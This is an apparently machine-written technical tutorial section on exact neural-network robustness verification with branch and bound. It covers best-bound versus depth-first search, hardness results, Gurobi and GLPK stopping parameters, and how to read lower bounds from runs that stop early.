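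### Best-bound and depth-first search

Step 1 does not specify which subproblem to choose. Best-bound search, also called best-first search, always chooses the one with the lowest bound. *Learning to optimize*, a 2024 tutorial, points out that the lower bound cannot rise until the solver has explored this subproblem, and that no rule gives a comparable guarantee for the incumbent.

Best-bound search raises L to a target t after the fewest possible relaxations, provided that the choice of ReLU to split depends only on the subproblem. Every open subproblem with a bound below t, inherited or computed, keeps L below t, so the solver must process it under any order. Best-bound search processes all of these subproblems before any others. To prove robustness, the target is any number just above 0.

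When the target is the true minimum, the same argument explains why best-bound search tends to produce small trees. Whether the solver processes subproblems whose bounds equal the minimum depends on how it breaks ties. *Branch and Bound in Mixed Integer Linear Programming Problems* (2021) therefore states only that some best-bound order solves the program with the fewest subproblems, a result it credits to Achterberg.

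Depth-first search takes the deepest open subproblem, follows one branch until it can discard a subproblem, and then backs up. Only one sibling waits at each level, so with 312 unstable ReLUs the search never holds more than 313 open subproblems. Best-bound search may move between distant parts of the tree and accumulate a far longer list. SAS's *The OPTMILP Procedure*, the manual for a commercial solver, warns that this can exhaust the memory when there is no good upper bound.

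Depth-first search also tends to find feasible solutions sooner, since they are more likely to appear deep in the tree, where splits have fixed many binary variables. Each relaxation differs little from the one before, so it takes less time to solve. *A nearly optimal randomized algorithm for explorable heap selection* (2022) cites experiments in which depth-first search was the faster of the two in many cases, even though it may process more subproblems.

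Depth-first search can be slow to raise the lower bound L. Suppose the root's two children had bounds of −0.2 and −0.25, and the search entered the first. L would stay at −0.25 until the search had finished everything below that child, which might take hours. If time ran out before then, the solver might have an excellent incumbent but a lower bound no better than the one it had in the first minute. With the same number of relaxations, best-bound search would raise L as high as any search order could, but might find a poorer incumbent.

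This trade-off favours best-bound search more in verification than in ordinary optimisation, because incumbents are easy to find and one with a positive objective value does not prove the property.

The order matters less if the verifier discards a subproblem when its lower bound reaches 0, instead of the incumbent's value. To prove a true property, it must then process the same subproblems in any order, again assuming that the choice of ReLU depends only on the subproblem. Ralphs similarly notes in *Computational Integer Programming* that pure depth-first search would be enough for optimisation if we knew the optimal value in advance. If we need only a yes or no, the verifier can therefore save memory by searching depth-first, but interrupting it will usually leave us with a lower L.

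A general solver that minimises the margin does not use 0 as the cutoff for discarding subproblems unless the user sets it. With U = 0.25, depth-first search may spend time on subproblems with bounds between 0 and 0.25, which do not prevent the proof, while others with negative bounds remain unprocessed.

### Searching for counterexamples

When a property is false, a single counterexample ends the search, so exploring subproblems in a good order can save most of the work. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABONN, a verifier that scores each subproblem by how likely it is to contain a counterexample. The score rises with depth and with how far the lower bound is below zero. Depth matters because each split removes some relaxation error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is stronger evidence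 of a real violation. ABONN usually follows the child with the higher score but sometimes tries the other, in case the score is misleading.

In their small example, the root has a bound of −2.7 and its children have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Exploring the second child first finds a counterexample after solving two fewer subproblems than working through the tree level by level. Best-bound search would also have explored the second child first.

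On 552 problems from five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN's largest speedups over existing verifiers were 15.2x on MNIST and 24.7x on CIFAR-10. According to De Palma and colleagues, the ReLU-splitting method of Bunel and colleagues already picks the subproblem with the lowest bound, so Fukuda and colleagues' description of existing branch and bound as taking subproblems in order of arrival does not fit every method. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) argues that ABONN's fixed policy does badly when its scores are misleading, and proposes a randomised search that can explore the tree differently on another attempt.

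### What presolve, heuristics and cuts add

General solvers usually mix the two orders. *A Study of Learning Search Approximation in Mixed Integer Branch and Bound* (2020) describes how SCIP, by default, goes depth-first until it reaches a dead end or a stopping rule interrupts it. SCIP then jumps to the subproblem with the best estimate, a score that combines the subproblem's lower bound with a penalty for binary variables that are still fractional. L may stay the same during each depth-first stretch.

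Several other techniques work alongside the search:

- **Presolve** simplifies the program before the first relaxation. It removes redundant constraints and tightens the limits on variables. In a ReLU network, this can shrink triangles and remove binary variables. Solvers repeat some of this work after each split, when the newly fixed ReLU may restrict others.
- **Heuristics** look for better incumbents. Under pure best-bound search, a lower U mainly saves memory, since the subproblems it discards were last in the queue anyway. Under depth-first search, it also saves time.
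- **Cuts** are extra inequalities that exclude some relaxed solutions but no true ones, so they can raise a subproblem's bound without a split.
- **Conflict analysis** examines subproblems that turned out to be empty and works out which combination of fixed ReLUs caused the contradiction. The solver can then discard any other subproblem with the same combination without solving its relaxation.

Some presolve steps also remove true solutions, as long as at least one optimal solution remains. Similarly, solvers keep only one solution from each set of symmetric ones. The open subproblems then no longer cover every allowed input with a margin below U, but L is still valid because the proof used only one minimising input.

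The proof also holds when the solver processes subproblems in parallel. Several processors can work on different parts of the tree, and L is the minimum over all of their open subproblems. Gamrath reports that a parallel version of SCIP solved one previously unsolved benchmark program in about 76 hours on 4,096 cores, after processing 3 billion subproblems.

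## Why solving time grows with the number of binary variables

Branch and bound solved the two-ReLU problem after five relaxations. A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k activation patterns, where a pattern lists which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. The network is linear on the part of the box where a given pattern holds, so an exact verifier could solve one linear program per pattern and keep the lowest minimum. That would take about a million programs for 20 unstable ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Each ReLU that a verifier proves stable halves this worst case, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out, so tighter neuron bounds can greatly reduce the work.

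Branch and bound usually discards most patterns in large groups, without checking each one, but results from complexity theory make it very unlikely that any exact method can do this efficiently for every network.

### Hardness results

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduces a verifier that extends the simplex method to ReLUs, and claims that deciding whether some allowed input violates a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

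The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause offers three options, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The network receives the variables as inputs, its ReLUs evaluate the clauses, and its output counts how many hold. But the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and the translation needs them to be exactly 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the part of the network meant to exclude the values in between accepted all of them. They replaced it with

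z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues made a different repair in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof, in which Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate without showing that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. The corrected certificate is the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU and is checked by solving one linear program. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than from the infinite number of points in the box.

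Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also prove NP-hardness for a separate class, networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a hardness result for one hidden layer that holds for any input region containing an open set, so restricting the inputs to a small box does not by itself make the problem easy.

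These results concern the search for a violation. Proving that a property holds may be harder still, because no known kind of certificate is short for every true property. A finished branch-and-bound tree, with multipliers for every leaf, certifies the property but may be enormous. If every true property had a tree of polynomial size, then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists doubt this, so some true properties probably have no small tree, whichever splits the solver chooses.

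General integer programs need no such assumption. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021) constructed packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems for which every branch-and-bound tree is exponentially large, even if the solver may split on whole-number combinations of variables instead of one variable at a time.

### Few inputs and narrow layers

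2^k is an upper bound on the number of activation patterns, and networks with few inputs can have far fewer. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 patterns occur on a region with nonzero area.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, the number of linear regions grows no faster than n^(hd). A verifier can enumerate these regions, and the paper proves that doing so is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The limit does not help with MNIST images, which have 784 inputs.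 For one layer of 1,000 ReLUs, it is 1,000^784, far larger than the 2^1,000 possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

A deep network can be hard to verify even if it has only one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. The proof stores all the true-or-false values in the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. A block two neurons wide, repeated once per digit, outputs zero only near numbers of this form. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The cases of two and three neurons per layer are open for arbitrary inputs.

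### Noise in the weights

Networks built from logical formulas look artificial, and the difficulty of verifying them might depend on exact coincidences between weights that a little noise would destroy. The simplex method gives some support for this idea, since it takes exponential time on certain contrived linear programs but polynomial expected time once slight random noise is added to them.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) argues that exact verification remains hard even with random noise in the network's parameters. In its model, an adversary chooses a network, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) then changes every weight and bias. The theorem states that if a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on every network after this noise, randomised algorithms could solve every problem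 in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which is almost as implausible as P = NP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1 before the noise.

The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish 3-SAT formulas that can be completely satisfied from those in which at least a tenth of the clauses must fail. Soltanalian translates a formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, plus one that is always inactive before the noise is added. The network's maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest possible number of failed clauses. The maxima for the two kinds of formula are therefore at least m/30 apart, and a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise can shift the output by an amount that also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise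 level the shift stays below m/60 with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The noise therefore almost never changes the correct answer, and finding that answer remains hard.

His experiments check parts of this argument. On 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs, a mixed-integer solver found the predicted maximum to within 10⁻¹⁴. He then added noise to small networks with 32 ReLUs and three inputs, computed their exact maxima, and combined up to 128 of them. At a noise level of 0.042, the answer was still correct in 69.5% of cases with one small network and 99.1% with 128. At 0.063, adding networks did not bring this rate close to 100%, because the noise systematically shifted the maxima in one direction.

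Soltanalian calls these experiments diagnostics and not evidence for the theorem. They do not measure how long verifiers take on trained networks. The theorem does not predict those times either, because an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added. Dey and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result, that branch-and-bound trees for one of their integer programs remain exponentially large after Gaussian noise is added.

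### Many copies of the two-ReLU network

The running example shows exponential growth directly, without any unproven assumption. Take n copies of the network, give copy i its own inputs pᵢ and qᵢ between −1 and 1, and add the outputs:

F = 2n + 0.25 − Σ [ReLU(pᵢ + qᵢ) + 0.5·ReLU(pᵢ − qᵢ)].

Each copy subtracts at most 2, so the true minimum is 0.25 for every n, and the property holds. In the triangle relaxation, each copy can subtract 2.5, so the root bound is 0.25 − 0.5n, which is −4.75 for ten copies and −14.75 for thirty.

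Suppose the solver splits the second ReLU of one copy. If this ReLU is inactive, the relaxed copy subtracts at most 0.5(p + q) + 1. If it is active, the copy subtracts at most

0.5(p + q) + 1 + 0.5(p − q) = p + 1.

Both expressions reach at most 2, so the bound rises by 0.5 in both children. After d such splits along a path, the bound is 0.25 − 0.5(n − d). If one copy is left unsplit, the bound is −0.25, which is too low to prove the property. The solver must therefore split the second ReLU of all n copies on every path, so the finished tree has 2^n leaves, or 1,024 for ten copies and about 1.07 billion for thirty.

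Splitting the first ReLUs as well cannot reduce this number. When the first ReLU is active, the relaxed copy can still subtract 2.5, as in the single network, so taking the active child at a split of a first ReLU does not raise the bound. Every leaf reached by taking only the active child at these splits therefore still needs all n splits of the second ReLUs, and there are at least 2^n such leaves.

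The time needed for each further gain doubles at every level. Suppose a solver handles 1,000 relaxations per second and searches thirty copies in best-bound order, splitting only the second ReLUs:

| Running time | Relaxations solved | Complete levels below the root | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 8 | −10.75 |
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 14 | −7.75 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 20 | −4.75 |
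| 1 day | 86.4 million | 25 | −2.25 |
| 25 days | 2.16 billion | 30 | 0.25 |

The bound rises with the logarithm of the work, by 10 in the first hour and by 2.5 over the next 23 hours. Longer time limits also helped verifiers little in measurements from 2025. With depth-first search, the overall bound would stay at −14.75 for more than 12 days, because one child of the root would keep its inherited bound until the solver had finished the other child's subtree.

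Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015) study a general form of this growth in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*. In their model, splitting on a variable always raises the bound by l in one child and by r in the other, and the total rise must be at least G at every leaf. If l = r, the tree roughly doubles each time G grows by l, as it does for the copies. If l and r differ, the tree still grows exponentially, but the rate depends strongly on the two gains. When G is 1,000, the tree is 323 million times as large with gains of 10 and 10 as with gains of 2 and 49.

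*Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019) notes that real gains vary, are not known in advance, and can be zero. The first ReLU in the example has gains of 0 and 1.5 at the root, so splitting it improves the bound in only one of the two subproblems.

Faster solvers raise the limit less than one might expect. Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hardness does not make a problem intractable in practice, and cite measured speedups of three to six orders of magnitude for mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s. If the speedup came only from solving each relaxation faster, a factor of a thousand would allow about ten more copies in the same time, and a factor of a million about twenty. But some of it comes from better algorithms, which can shrink the tree.

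A solver that detects independent parts avoids the exponential growth in this example. The copies share no inputs, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima, a fact Soltanalian uses (for maxima) to combine his small networks. Each copy takes three relaxations if the solver splits its second ReLU first, so thirty copies take 90 relaxations instead of about two billion. But a very small weight connecting each copy to the next would make the parts dependent and hardly change the bounds. A leaf's bound of −0.25 would still be negative, and the tree would still need 2^n leaves. In a fully connected layer of a trained network, every ReLU usually depends on all the inputs, so an exact separation is unlikely.

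### The same number of ReLUs, different solving times

Thirty copies contain 60 unstable ReLUs, but the size of the tree also depends on the true minimum. Increasing the constant by 5 raises the true minimum to 5.25 and the root bound to −9.75. Then 20 splits on each path are enough to make the bound positive, and the tree has about one million leaves instead of one billion. If the true minimum is 15.25, the root bound is 0.25 and the solver does not need to split.

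*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes the difficulty of an instance with several numbers, including the minimum margin, the share of unstable neurons, and the number of distinct linear pieces in the box. The share of unstable neurons cannot replace the number of linear pieces because it does not measure how many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs occur.

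Older measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. Tjeng and colleagues recorded the number of unstable ReLUs and the solving time for each test image, using Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight processor cores. They also counted the classes the verifier could rule out in advance because their highest possible score was below the lowest possible score of another class. The table gives averages per image. A node count of zero means the solver did not branch.

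| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes ruled out | Time (s) | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, for a good relaxed bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Small convolutional, on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 | 750 |
| Large convolutional, for a good relaxed bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 | 8.2 |
| Two hidden layers, on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 87 |
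| One hidden layer, for a good semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 | 4,641 |
| Residual (CIFAR-10), for a good relaxed bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 | 41 |

The first five networks classify MNIST digits with ε = 0.1, and the residual network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 8/255. The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to solving time. The network with 500 ReLUs took the longest, about twenty times as long as the one with 107,496.

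The first two rows are the closest comparison because the networks have the same architecture. The second network had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long. This increase is far below the worst case, in which 425 more unstable ReLUs would multiply the number of patterns by about 10^128. The work was also uneven across images, which the averages don't show. The median number of nodes was zero for both networks, so at least half of the images needed no branching. At the 95th percentile, the number of nodes was still zero for the first network but 3,529 for the second.

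The measured time includes work other than the search. For the first network, computing the neuron bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues also stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds, so the averages for networks with many timeouts are too low.

Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solving time follows the number of unstable ReLUs, and the number of classes not yet ruled out, more closely than the total number of ReLUs. The table supports this only loosely. The residual network had by far the most unstable ReLUs but took less time to solve than three of the other networks. Versions of the small convolutional network trained and tested at larger values of ε do not fit the pattern either. One had 116 unstable ReLUs on average and took 7.3 seconds, while another had 173 and took 5.1 seconds.

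Training probably explains part of this. A network trained for a good relaxed bound tends to have fewer unstable ReLUs. Its relaxation is also closer to the true minimum, so the solver has a smaller gap to close by splitting. Comparing the first two rows cannot separate these two effects.

Tjeng and colleagues also changed the weights of the slowest network while keeping all 500 ReLUs. They set the smallest 90% of the weights in its hidden layer and the smallest 25% in its output layer to zero, then rescaled the rest. The average time fell from 312 seconds to 22, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16.5% to 0.8%. The error on ordinary test images rose from 4.18% to 4.93%. They had expected sparser weights to help by shrinking the program and reducing numerical problems, but some of the ReLUs may also have become stable.

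## Stopping Gurobi or GLPK early and reading the result

When a run stops early, only its lower bound can prove that a property holds. What the bound proves depends on what the program minimises. Gurobi and GLPK report the bound differently.

### The bound and the incumbent's value

Gurobi stores the outcome of a run as attributes of the model. Gurobi's *Model Attributes* defines ObjVal as the objective value of the current solution and ObjBound as the best known bound on the optimum. In a minimisation, ObjVal is therefore U and ObjBound is L.

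In the five-relaxation search of the two-ReLU network, a run that stopped after the fourth relaxation would have an ObjVal of 0.25 and an ObjBound of −0.25. A script that checked only whether ObjVal is positive would correctly accept the property, but by luck. If the constant were 1.75, the property would be false, and the same script would still accept it if the solver had found only the point (0, 0), where ObjVal is 1.75.

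In a maximisation, ObjBound is an upper bound. A verifier that maximises the rival's score minus the correct class's score has a proof when ObjBound is negative. The solver can also maximise a ReLU's input z to find its upper limit u. If the run stops early, ObjBound is still a valid u, though perhaps a loose one. ObjVal may be smaller than values z can reach, so using it as u could exclude real inputs from the program. Tjeng and colleagues recommend stopped runs for finding these limits, contradicting an earlier claim by Cheng and colleagues that stopped runs give no useful bounds.

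Some details affect how a script should read the result:

- ObjBound is available only after the run has ended. During the run, a callback (a function of the user's that the solver calls as it works) has to ask for MIP_OBJBND instead.
- If the solver has found no solution, asking for ObjVal produces an error. ObjBound may still contain a useful bound.
- The objective must include its constant. If the example's program minimised −y₁ − 0.5y₂ without the 2.25, the bound would have to exceed −2.25 to prove the property.

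### Margin, distance and feasibility

A robustness question can be posed as minimising the margin, minimising the distance to a misclassified input, or solving a pure feasibility problem. All three can settle the question if the solver finishes, but they give different information if it stops early.

Minimising the margin over a fixed box gives a lower bound on it. A bound of −0.25 proves that the rival class never leads by more than 0.25 in the box, but it doesn't prove robustness. A verifier can cover all the rivals in a single program instead of solving one program per rival.

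In the second formulation, Tjeng and colleagues minimise the distance between the original input and a changed input that the network misclassifies. A lower bound on this distance is a certified radius, since no misclassified input can be closer than the bound. The same bound is therefore enough to prove that the network is robust around the original input for every ε below that radius.

The feasibility problem has a constant objective of 0, as in Lomuscio and Maganti's program, so its lower bound stays at 0 however much of the box the solver has ruled out. An ObjBound of 0 in such a run is not a bound on the margin.

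In the running example, distance means the largest change to any coordinate, and the nearest input with a margin of zero is (1.125, 1.125). This input is outside the box [−1, 1]², so the distance search needs a larger set of allowed inputs, here [−2, 2]². The solver splits the second ReLU first.

| Relaxations solved | Margin, ε = 1 | Distance | Feasibility, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least −0.25 | Radius 0 | No useful number |
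| 3 | At least 0.25: proven | Radius 0.25 | Infeasible: proven |
| 7 | | Radius 1.125: exact | |

After three relaxations, the margin run has proven robustness for ε = 1, while the distance run has certified a radius of only 0.25 because it uses a larger set of inputs. Each ReLU input in the distance run ranges from −4 to 4, so the upper side of its triangle is 0.5z + 2 instead of 0.5z + 1. At the root, both relaxed outputs can be 2 even at the unchanged input (0, 0). This makes the relaxed margin −0.75, so the relaxed problem satisfies the misclassification constraint without any change to the input.

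The same effect appears in a tutorial for MIPVerify, the Julia package that Tjeng and colleagues released with their paper. The tutorial looks for the smallest change to an image of a 7, measured by the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm), that makes a small network classify it as a 9. With no limit on the change, Gurobi took 43 seconds to prove that the minimum is 0.046, and its lower bound passed 0.03 only after 35 seconds. When each pixel's change was limited to 0.03, Gurobi proved within 0.23 seconds that no solution existed. A limit of 0.05, just above the true minimum, reduced the total time from 41 seconds to 14. If ε is known in advance, it therefore helps to add it to the program as a constraint, whichever objective is used.

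The norm also has to be stated with the radius. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance. For L2, the tutorial's objective is the squared distance, so its optimum of 0.498 means a radius of 0.705. A lower bound from a stopped run is also on the squared distance, so its square root is the lower bound on the radius. The quadratic L2 objective took 815 seconds to solve, compared with 56 for L1.

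### Gurobi's stopping rules

The latest release found in Gurobi's announcements is Gurobi (2026), version 13.0.3, which came out in August. Five of its parameters matter most for a verifier:

- **TimeLimit** stops the run after a number of seconds.
- **NodeLimit** stops it after a number of explored subproblems.
- **MIPGap** stops it when the gap, as a share of the incumbent's value, is small enough. The default is 0.0001.
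- **BestBdStop** stops it when the bound reaches a chosen value. The default for a minimisation is infinity, so this rule is off.
- **BestObjStop** stops it when the incumbent reaches a chosen value. The default is minus infinity.

With the default settings, Gurobi runs until the lower bound on the margin is within 0.01% of the incumbent, even if the bound becomes positive earlier.

In the thirty-copy network with its constant raised by 5, the solver needs about a million leaves to get a positive lower bound and about a billion to raise that bound to the minimum. Setting BestBdStop to 0.001 would save more than 99.9% of the search.

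The threshold should be slightly above zero because a bound of exactly zero does not prove a positive margin. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* recommends a small tolerance for both stopping values, since rounding can keep the solver from detecting that it has reached the exact value. If the true minimum is 0.0005, the lower bound never reaches a threshold of 0.001, but the solver can still finish normally and return a positive bound. Rounding also affects how far above zero a reported bound must be to count as proof, which is a separate question. BestObjStop can be set to −0.001 in the same run so that the solver also stops when it finds a clear counterexample.

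MIPGap is a less direct way to check for a proof. Gurobi computes the gap as |ObjBound − ObjVal| / |ObjVal|. For a positive incumbent this is 1 − L/U, which is below 100% exactly when L is positive. So if the incumbent's margin is positive and the logged gap is under 100%, the property is already proved. The two-ReLU network, stopped at L = −0.25 and U = 0.25, has a gap of 200%. When U is negative, the property is false whatever the gap is. When U is 0, Gurobi returns infinity.

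The tutorial tests four of these rules on the 7-to-9 search, where the bound is a certified radius. All runs use the same neuron-bound method and four processor threads.

| Rule | Time (s) | ObjVal | ObjBound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, default gap | 43.0 | 0.0461 | 0.0461 | Optimal |
| TimeLimit = 10 | 10.0 | 0.2051 | 0 | Time limit |
| BestObjStop = 0.2 | 11.6 | 0.1476 | 0 | Objective limit |
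| BestBdStop = 0.02 | 29.4 | 0.0538 | 0.0208 | Objective limit |
| MIPGap = 0.4 | 31.9 | 0.0461 | 0.0290 | Optimal |

Only the last two of the stopped runs certified anything. The ten-second run found an adversarial image but left the radius at 0.

The status column does not reliably show what a run proved. The run with a MIPGap of 0.4 ended as "optimal" even though its bound was 37% below the incumbent, because "optimal" means only that the gap is within the requested tolerance. Two other runs both ended as USER_OBJ_LIMIT, although one stopped on its incumbent and the other on its bound. Gurobi's *optimization status codes* defines this status to cover both cases. A verifier should therefore read ObjBound after every run, including runs that end at a time or node limit.

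Time limits are also approximate. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* warns that the solver may not check a limit until well after passing it, so a verifier with a hard deadline should set the solver's limit somewhat earlier.

### Getting the bound out of GLPK

GLPK's time limit, tm_lim, is in milliseconds, so one minute is 60,000. *The integer optimization solver control parameter object*, a guide to these settings in Python, describes the gap tolerance, mip_gap, as relative. GLPK returns a different code for each limit, so a script can tell a run that stopped at its gap tolerance from one that finished.

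GLPK has no setting like BestBdStop and no attribute like ObjBound. After the search, glp_mip_obj_val returns the incumbent's value, but GLPK has already deleted the tree and its bounds, so a user can only get the lower bound while the solver is running. The progress lines in the terminal show it next to the incumbent's value, the gap and the number of open subproblems.

A program can get the bound through a callback. GLPK takes the callback's address in the field cb_func and a pointer to the user's own data in cb_info. The callback then needs three steps:

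1. Call glp_ios_best_node, which returns the number of the open subproblem with the best bound. In a minimisation, this is the lowest one. A result of 0 means that no subproblems are open.
2. Pass that number to glp_ios_node_bound, which returns the subproblem's bound. This is L, and the callback should save it in the user's data so that it survives the end of the run.
3. If L is above the chosen threshold, call glp_ios_terminate to stop the search.

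The first step can return a child that GLPK has not yet processed, but its inherited bound is still valid.

GLPK lets the user choose between depth-first search, breadth-first search, best local bound and a projection heuristic. The default, best local bound, is the best-bound search described earlier, so it suits runs that may have to stop early.

### A distance search in the log

Another MIPVerify tutorial prints a complete Gurobi log for the same image and target, a 9. The network has hidden layers of 40 and 20 ReLUs, and each of the 60 needs a binary variable because the changes to the image are unrestricted. The distance is the L1 norm, the package's default. A separate run that sets this norm explicitly has the same minimum, 4.641859.

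| Time (s) | Subproblems explored | Incumbent | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,975 | 5.92 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 3,375 | 5.75 | 0.42 | 92.7% |
| 17 | 5,785 | 4.66 | 1.68 | 64.0% |
| 20 | 7,053 | 4.66 | 2.04 | 56.1% |
| 22 | 8,453 | 4.64 | 2.74 | 40.9% |
| 25 | 9,569 | 4.64 | 3.68 | 20.8% |
| 26.7 | 10,523 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 0% |

If Gurobi had stopped at 20 seconds, it would have proved that no image within an L1 distance of 2.04 is classified as a 9. The incumbent, an image at distance 4.66 that the network classifies as a 9, would have shown that the true radius is no larger than 4.66. The proof covers only this one target, so an image classified as some other digit might be closer. An L1 radius also gives only a weak guarantee for L∞. An image has 784 pixels, so an L1 radius of 4.64 guarantees that changes of up to 0.006 per pixel are safe, while the exact L∞ search found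 a true limit of 0.046.

At 17 seconds, the incumbent was already within 0.4% of the minimum, but the lower bound was only 36% of it. A user who watched only the incumbent would have thought the search was nearly finished. The bound did not move during the first eight seconds, although Gurobi explored almost 2,000 subproblems and found much closer adversarial images in that time.

These times exclude the four minutes or so that the package spent computing neuron bounds before the search began, so a 25-second limit on the search would have saved almost no time overall.

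The tutorial then repeats the task twice. The second run recomputed the neuron bounds with a time limit on each of the small programs, and four of them reached the limit. The resulting main program may have differed slightly from the first. Its search took 84.5 seconds and 31,449 subproblems, and after 25 seconds the certified radius was 0.66 instead of 3.68.

In the second run, the bound rose faster over time. Between 15 and 75 seconds, it rose by 0.55, 0.77, 0.90 and 1.14 in successive 15-second periods. For the thirty-copy network, which also has 60 binary variables, the bound's rise slows over time because the number of open subproblems doubles at each level. In the second run, that number fell from 2,845 at 50 seconds to 846 at 80 seconds. One image on one small network can't establish what is typical, but it does show that a bound that rises slowly at first can rise faster later.

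The third run used the same program as the second and explored exactly the same number of subproblems, but its bound after 60 seconds was 2.71 instead of 2.56 because the computer had worked slightly faster. Gurobi's *WorkLimit* makes results repeatable by limiting computing work instead of seconds. The same program with the same settings on the same hardware then always stops at the same point. One unit of work is very roughly a second on one thread.

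### Undecided images in a test set

When the solver leaves some test images undecided, the robust error, which Tjeng and colleagues call the adversarial error, can only be bounded. If the solver finds a counterexample for V of N images and leaves T undecided, the error is between V/N and (V + T)/N, an interval whose width is the share of undecided images.

Tjeng and colleagues report such intervals for the 10,000 MNIST test images, from the runs whose solving times appear in the previous section. Current verifiers would probably leave fewer images undecided than the 2017 version of Gurobi did in those runs.

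| Network and training | Counterexample found | Undecided | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, for a good relaxed bound | 273 | 1 | 2.73% to 2.74% |
| Small convolutional, for a good relaxed bound | 438 | 0 | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, on adversarial examples | 421 | 300 | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| One hidden layer, for a good semidefinite bound | 1,436 | 1,645 | 14.36% to 30.81% |

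Intervals that don't overlap give a definite ranking. The large convolutional network is the most robust of the four on this test set, and the network with one hidden layer is the least robust. The two small convolutional networks can't be ranked, because the 4.38% for one lies within the other's interval of 4.21% to 7.21%.

If the solver's answers are correct, this interval is certain to contain the test set's error, whereas a statistical confidence interval can miss it. Values near the middle of the interval shouldn't be treated as more likely than values near its ends. The solver could not decide the remaining images in 20 minutes, so there is no reason to expect them to split evenly between robust and vulnerable.

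Tjeng and colleagues used the feasibility formulation for these tests, so a timeout gave no bound on the margin. On the network with one hidden layer, a verifier by Raghunathan and colleagues certified 372 of the images on which the MILP solver had timed out. Combining the two sets of proofs lowers the upper end from 30.81% to 27.09%.

The choice of solver also changes the interval. In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues repeat the test with GLPK and Cbc, another free solver, on the small convolutional network trained for a good relaxed bound. The last row combines a gradient-based attack with the best earlier certificates.

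| Method | Adversarial error | Undecided | Mean time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Cbc | 4.30% to 4.82% | 0.52% | 18.9 |
| GLPK | 3.50% to 7.30% | 3.80% | 35.8 |
| Attack and earlier certificates | 4.11% to 5.82% | 1.71% | |

GLPK's lower and upper bounds were both worse than those in the last row, so on this network an exact formulation with a slow solver was less informative than an attack combined with a relaxation. This may be partly because GLPK leaves its cut generators off by default, though the comparison does not test this. GLPK's mean time is also hard to interpret. If it had run for 1,200 seconds on every undecided image (3.8% of the total), those runs alone would have raised the mean to more than 45 seconds, so some of them must have ended sooner.

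Gurobi decided every image, so its results also show the correct answers for the images that the other solvers left undecided. Of the 380 images that GLPK left undecided, 88 had a counterexample and 292 were robust. The midpoint of GLPK's interval, 5.4%, would have been a poor estimate of the true error.

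## Rounding errors in the reported bound

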